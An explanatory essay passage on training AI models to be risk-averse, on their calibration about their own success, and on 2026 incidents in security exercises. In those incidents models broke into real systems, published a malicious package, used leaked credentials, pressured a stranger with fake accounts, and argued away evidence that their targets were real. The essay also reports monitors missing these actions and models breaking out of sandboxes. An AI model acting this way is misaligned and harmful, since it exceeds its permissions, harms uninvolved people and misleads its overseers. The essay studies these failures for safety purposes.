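Developers can also deliberately change a model's attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster retrained Llama 3.1 8B towards two values of $\beta$, 0.0001 and 0.0045. On investments it had not seen in training, the model's choices implied values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. These are close to the targets, but the new questions had the same form as the training questions.

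Thornley and MacAskill's proposal requires that an AI trained to be cautious with small bets also be cautious with enormous ones. Training may have to use small bets because a sufficiently capable AI might recognise pretend gambles, and its trainers can afford to offer only small sums of real money.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) builds on an attempt by Zhang and colleagues to measure how far such training generalizes. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on choices between a good chance of a modest payment, labelled "Cooperate", and a smaller chance of an astronomically large prize, labelled "Rebel". The model chose "Cooperate" about 2% of the time before training and about 70% after training on worked examples. Two other training methods reached 52% and 39%.

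Going from 2% to 70% cooperation on stakes so far beyond the training range is a large effect, but it is far from a safeguard. If ten such AIs each faced the choice once and decided independently, the chance that all ten would cooperate would be under 3%.

Dhoot and colleagues tried describing a character instead of showing examples. They wrote short sets of first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control", together with the utility function that Thornley and MacAskill recommend and the same value of $\alpha$, 0.01. They put the statements in the instructions of one copy of a model and trained a second copy, which did not see them, to answer as the first would. The training questions were 960 open-ended situations, from personal finance to charity grants, and none had the format of the later test.

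The method worked unevenly across the four models, which had between 9 and 31 billion parameters:

- Both Gemma 4 models learned almost everything that their teachers could do. The two Qwen models improved much less on average, although with the statements in their instructions they had done about as well as Gemma.
- When the researchers changed the form of the test, for instance by replacing numbers with words such as "likely" or making the model act through a tool, the best-trained Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95% of the time. Models trained on worked gambles managed between 46 and 57%. On Gemma, the older methods did as well or better.
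- The caution carried over strongly to computing time in the Gemma models, but more weakly to lives saved and to money belonging to a user.
- The largest Gemma model became too cautious. On gambles close to the point where the choice should flip, it answered without calculating and turned down bets that it should have accepted.

The model's caution transfers only weakly to other people's money and lives, and this is partly intentional. One of the statements is that the model should apply its caution only to its own resources and follow users' wishes about theirs. That makes sense if the aim is to make rebellion unattractive, but it doesn't make the model more cautious about harms such as damage to the ozone layer.

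The training also made all four models more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. This was the largest consistent side effect in a set of questionnaires. Measures of power-seeking and interest in wealth changed little, while the models' expressed wish to survive shifted in different directions. Scores on general knowledge tests hardly changed.

Impatience could undo part of the benefit, because an AI that had learned both to dislike gambles and to want its rewards soon might skip a trial that a more patient one would wait for. The questionnaires do not show whether the models would behave this way, so this is worth testing before anyone relies on the method.

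### How much choices on paper reveal

Almost none of these experiments involved real consequences, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's answers to lottery questions may not predict how it acts as an agent. They cite other research in which models' stated preferences did not correlate strongly with their actions. They have not yet tested whether a model's attitude to risk in their experiments predicts risky behaviour such as cheating on a task.

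The coin tosses have even odds, so they don't test the small probabilities that matter most for catastrophe. A model that is neutral between 10 points and an even chance of 20 might weigh a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster correctly, ignore it, or refuse any option that carries it. People are known to distort small probabilities, and the coin-toss results don't show whether models do.

A model's attitude to risk can also change easily with the prompt. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to imagine being frightened, it almost stopped gambling, however good the odds. When they told it to be angry, it gambled more, even where the gamble had the lower average payoff. Dozens of irrelevant additions to Mikaelson and colleagues' prompts had little effect on leading models, but those additions were mild, such as a remark that a financial adviser would review the answer. An agent at work reads a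 lot of text that is less mild.

Lottery questions also list every outcome, which real tasks don't. In a real task, the AI's attitude to a danger makes no difference until it has noticed the danger.

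## Would an agent notice that it had left familiar ground?

An agent can keep to what it can predict only if it knows where its predictions stop being reliable. Most of the earlier examples gave the agent this knowledge by supplying the odds, or at least a range for them. A real agent has to judge how far to trust its own forecasts.

### Confidence that matches the record

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the forecasts it makes with confidence $c$, a share $c$ should come true:

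$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

A calibrated forecaster's 90% predictions come true nine times out of ten. If only seven in ten come true, the forecaster is overconfident.

Checking the reliability of an agent's forecasts takes many forecasts of the same kind with known outcomes, which the agent lacks for novel interventions. Suppose it has carried out some kind of intervention 20 times without a failure. The true failure rate could still be 14%, because at that rate 20 successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence, the agent would need about 300 successes in a row. Theory can fill some of the gap, but nobody can test the theory with 300 full-scale releases into the stratosphere.

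A good overall record can also hide a bad record on novel actions. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 forecasts, all with 90% confidence. Of the 950 about familiar actions, 92% come true, and of the 50 about novel actions, 52% do. That is 874 plus 26 correct forecasts, or 900 in total, so the agent is perfectly calibrated on average even though its forecasts about novel actions, which matter most here, are little better than a coin toss.

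Calibration is not enough, either. An agent that succeeds at 60% of its tasks and says "60%" before each one is calibrated, but it can't tell which tasks it will fail. To stay within its regime, it must also be more confident about tasks it will complete than about tasks it will fail.

### Can reasoning replace trial and error?

Some people doubt that any amount of intelligence would solve this problem. *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, a LessWrong post, argues that know-how comes from failure. In replies to readers, its author explains that most theory exists because somebody tried something and wrote down what happened. An AI attempting something radically new would have no such notes, so the author fears that a superintelligence could kill people by accident, for instance by botching some very advanced physics. But the author also thinks that an AI might become reluctant to do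 some of what people ask if it knew it could destroy itself in ways it did not understand. This kind of self-confinement depends on the agent recognising its own ignorance.

One reader replied that existing data contain far more know-how than anyone has extracted, so the results of many untried actions may already follow from what people know. Another thought that mistakes would almost disappear at extreme levels of intelligence, because such an AI would simulate molecules from atoms, cells from molecules, and so on up to people and the world. This reader argued that all atoms of one kind obey the same rules, so a little data is enough to determine the few unknowns in a simulation with millions of parts. The one exception was that simulating a smarter AI amounts to building it. The reader thought a wise AI would understand this and take its time, since a delay of 1,000 years is tiny in a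 universe that might last a trillion.

The exception contains the best reply to the post. A good reasoner doesn't need to know what lies beyond its regime if it recognizes its ignorance, because it can then widen its error bars and allow for being wrong. This works for gaps the reasoner can identify. The climate AI can see that nobody has measured the new particle's chemistry at stratospheric temperatures, so it can treat its ozone forecast as more uncertain.

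Gaps in an agent's own assumptions are harder to notice. The argument about simulations assumes that the real world has the same structure as the simulation. If the simulation leaves out a chemical reaction, its forecasts will be just as precise, and running it again will not reveal the omission. The agent that underestimated its own error in the optimizer's curse example had this problem.

An agent could reduce the problem by keeping a separate score for its forecasts about actions it had never tried. If a third of those forecasts had missed badly, it could give the next one about the same chance of missing, without knowing what would go wrong. But it can only get such a score by trying new actions and sometimes failing. The post's claim that failure is necessary therefore seems right, though the failures can be small if the agent chooses its first attempts well. The score would also mislead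 if the next untried action were much stranger than the earlier ones.

### How well models forecast their own success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated how many it would solve. Most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Among Claude models, though, the more capable ones were less overconfident and better at predicting which tasks they would solve.

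In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline nine programming contracts in a row, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. The researchers chose contracts so that each model had an even chance of succeeding. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only those it could complete would average 50 cents per contract offered. Some models learned from their losses. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth one, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting and made about nothing. All of the models kept predicting that they would succeed more than half the time, even when they could see that they had failed half the time.

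Given those estimates, the models' decisions came close to maximizing expected utility, so the fault lay in the estimates. An overconfident agent can follow a careful rule and still take bad gambles. In the earlier example, an agent that expected to achieve 100 by familiar means needed a better than 83% chance of success to risk losing all of it for another 20. If it believes the chance is 90% when it is really 75%, it expects 108 from the gamble and gets 90 on average.

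A third experiment tested whether models notice trouble as it develops. The models worked on 499 longer software tasks and estimated their chance of success after every step. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each task. Instead, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models gained confidence even on tasks they went on to fail, though more slowly than on tasks they went on to solve. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

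The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now several releases old. The first two experiments also had to switch reasoning off so that the models could not solve the task before giving an estimate. According to *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a later survey of research on models' knowledge of themselves, smaller models are overconfident on tasks of every kind, and larger ones mainly on difficult tasks. If that continues, more capable models will still be overconfident, but less often and mostly on tasks near the limit of their abilities.

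*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) reports another test, in which researchers asked models to write a multiple-choice question they would probably fail. Nearly all of them wrote factual questions whose answers they clearly knew. This result is less damning than it looks, because a model that can supply the right answer should also be able to choose it, which makes the request close to a trick. Still, a model that understood itself well would have pointed this out, and none did.

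### Models that broke into real systems

In these tests, the models had to predict only whether they could do a task. In 2026, several models faced the more serious question of whether the computers they were attacking belonged to real people.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four such incidents in September. All four happened in security exercises built by the same outside firm. Each exercise asked a model to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve secret data. The model was told that it had no internet access, but the firm had misconfigured the system and left the connection open. The model was not told which computers were off limits. As is usual in such tests, the safeguards that normally block hacking were off.

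| Model | What it did | What it took its targets to be |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then used a security firm's leaked credentials to enter its database | Part of a simulation |
| An unreleased research model | Broke into a stranger's system after its own target shut down | Part of a sealed copy of the internet, until it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a real company's user records and deleted an account | Real, but included in the exercise |
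| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of a stranger's server and read someone's personal information | Part of the exercise |

Mythos 5 caused Anthropic the most concern. It had read that an employee of the fictional company regularly installed a package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and it decided to publish a malicious package under that name. PyPI required an email address, so the model spent hundreds of steps looking for a phone number to register one, and briefly looked for cryptocurrency to pay for it. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security firms that scan new packages for threats.

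In July, Anthropic said that its models appeared to attack real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. By September it had concluded that it should not have relied on the models' own account of what they believed. It now describes two faults. One is recklessness, and the other is biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on.

The evidence of bias comes from showing the same information to fresh copies of Mythos 5, one item at a time and without the history of the task. The copies judged that 79% of the items came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated its evidence as coming from real systems in 1% of its steps, treated it as part of the simulation in 72%, and did not address the question in the rest.

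The comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat. The fresh copies had to answer a direct question, which nobody asked the original model during its run. The testers had also told the original model that it had no internet access, and the copies had no such reason to doubt that the internet was real. But even a strong initial belief that it was in a simulation should not have lasted long in a run of nearly 1,900 steps. Suppose the model began 99% sure, and each sign of reality was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent signs would raise the probability that the internet was real to about 56%, and ten would raise it to 91%.

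Instead, the model became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic paused the run at different points and asked it about this. Shortly after the model decided to publish the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility, but by the time it published it, almost none did. The Sonnet models in the software experiment also became more confident as they worked, though about something less serious.

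The research model tried harder to find out, spending about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a replica. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of its evidence to be real, while the model itself judged only 31% to be real. Almost no observation could count against its theory, because a perfect copy of the internet would look the same as the original. A good reasoner in that position would have to ask how likely it was that anyone had copied the whole internet for a security exercise, and what would happen if nobody had.

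### A failure to predict or a failure to care?

After Mythos 5 attacked real systems, Anthropic reran it from the point at which it settled on its plan, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. This suggests that misjudging where it was does not fully explain why the model attacked real systems.

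When asked, the model was also more likely to admit that real people might be affected, though the difference was small and uncertain. If it admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Asked why it was proceeding, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1 and 2%. It also said that its next step was only to register an account, and that it would abort if it met identity checks that looked genuine.

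A low probability does not excuse the plan, though. Suppose that retrieving the data in a simulation is worth 1, and that the same actions on the real internet do harm $H$. Going ahead has a positive expected value only if

$$0.95 \times 1 > 0.05 \times H$$

which means that $H$ must be less than 19. At 1%, it must be less than 99. The model would have needed to think that attacking strangers was less than 19, or 99, times as bad as failing an exercise. This was a matter of values, and the model could have settled it without knowing whether the internet was real.

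After Anthropic added a line stating that the server was on the public internet and was not a copy, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it searched for a simulated way to publish it. It seems to have cared about not harming real people, but not enough to look for evidence that it might be harming them.

The balance of faults was different in the other incidents. Opus 4.7 easily recognized that the company was real. It assumed that it had permission, and in replays it questioned this in only 1.5% of cases. Evidence that the company had existed for years did not change its conduct. A notice forbidding access cut the share of runs in which it touched the site from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction cut it to zero. Permission therefore affected its conduct, but it did not check whether it had permission. The research model's main fault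 was in how it judged the evidence, since it never attacked when it saw only unambiguous evidence that its targets were real. In those cases, however, it always looked for other targets that might be simulated instead of giving up.

A separate incident gives stronger evidence of indifference. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the stranger into accepting it.

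In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restaged this attack in a simulation. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work to add facts indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. After 16 edits, it still went on with the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the notes, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they said doing so would harm real people.

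Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the models made about whether the maintainer was real, and every such argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. A model that merely reasoned poorly would sometimes have erred in the other direction.

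These results differ from Anthropic's on whether plain evidence stops Mythos 5, possibly in part because the evidence appeared in different places. Anthropic put its decisive line in the latest output the model had read, while AISI put its edits in the notes. In another of Anthropic's tests, a reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. What the model already knew seems to have influenced it less as the work went on.

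The failure was partly one of prediction, but the model had the ability to predict correctly, since copies of it could read the evidence correctly. The better explanation is that its drive to finish the task affected what it concluded. This is worse than the indifference discussed earlier, because the model behaved as if it had a reason to avoid finding out about harm, rather than merely lacking a reason to find out. Better forecasting alone would not correct that, because the model would still have to want to know the answer.

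### What the replications show

To see whether the behaviour was typical, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving someone, in 82% of cases. Claude Opus 5 did so in 31%, and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In a separate set of tasks outside cybersecurity, models could succeed only by probing or breaking out of a restricted environment. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

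Anthropic advises caution about the absolute rates. Another AI ran the simulations and was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often impossible tasks with unclear limits arise in ordinary use. The models took severely harmful actions only after saying that something about the situation was fake, and this time they were right. AI graders also classified most of the results. Anthropic adds that in the real incidents the models pursued only their assigned task and did not try to hide what they had done. It also says that the safeguards on its released models would have made such attacks very difficult.

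The doubt about simulations applies to AISI's work too. A model that says an attack would harm a real person, and then attacks, may privately suspect that it is in a test. Opus 5.5 did not attack in these experiments, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected a test. Newer models are not always better. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this OpenAI model carried out such attacks more often than its predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

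An outside investigation could help settle some of this. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's staff for at least eight weeks. METR had apparently not published its findings by early December 2026. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different document for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only that document.

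### Why the models were so ready to think it was a game

Anthropic's training environments may explain part of the error. Many training tasks are simulations, so a model that concludes "this is probably simulated" is usually right during training. Anthropic suspects that its models have learned to assume this whenever they are uncertain. If so, the real internet was outside the regime in which they had learned to judge their surroundings, and a habit that worked in training misled them. In a small number of training tasks, Mythos 5 had also excused reckless acts on the ground that nothing was real, and it once paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card.

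The set-up of the exercises made matters worse. Anthropic's preliminary account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reports that falsely telling the models they had no internet access may have led them to doubt that what they saw was real. The company now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new instruction still applies if a model finds that it has access, so the discovery doesn't give the model a reason to doubt what it sees.

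Monitoring by another AI does not fully solve the problem, because the monitor can accept the same bad reasoning. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about half when it could see the actions but not the model's explanations.

Giving models an acceptable way to stop seems to help more. The research model attacked its neighbours after its own target had shut down. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty, the model did so in every run, within four steps of discovering the shutdown. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried eight times to abandon its task, but the command to do so did not work.

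Developers can also train models to accept failure. Anthropic prepared a few training tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and that rewarded the model only for giving up. It left them out of training for the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it feared that they made the model lazy, and now calls that decision a mistake. A version trained with more such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. That version still found reasons to exceed the limits in some runs, and the scale covered only dangers that Anthropic had already thought to test.
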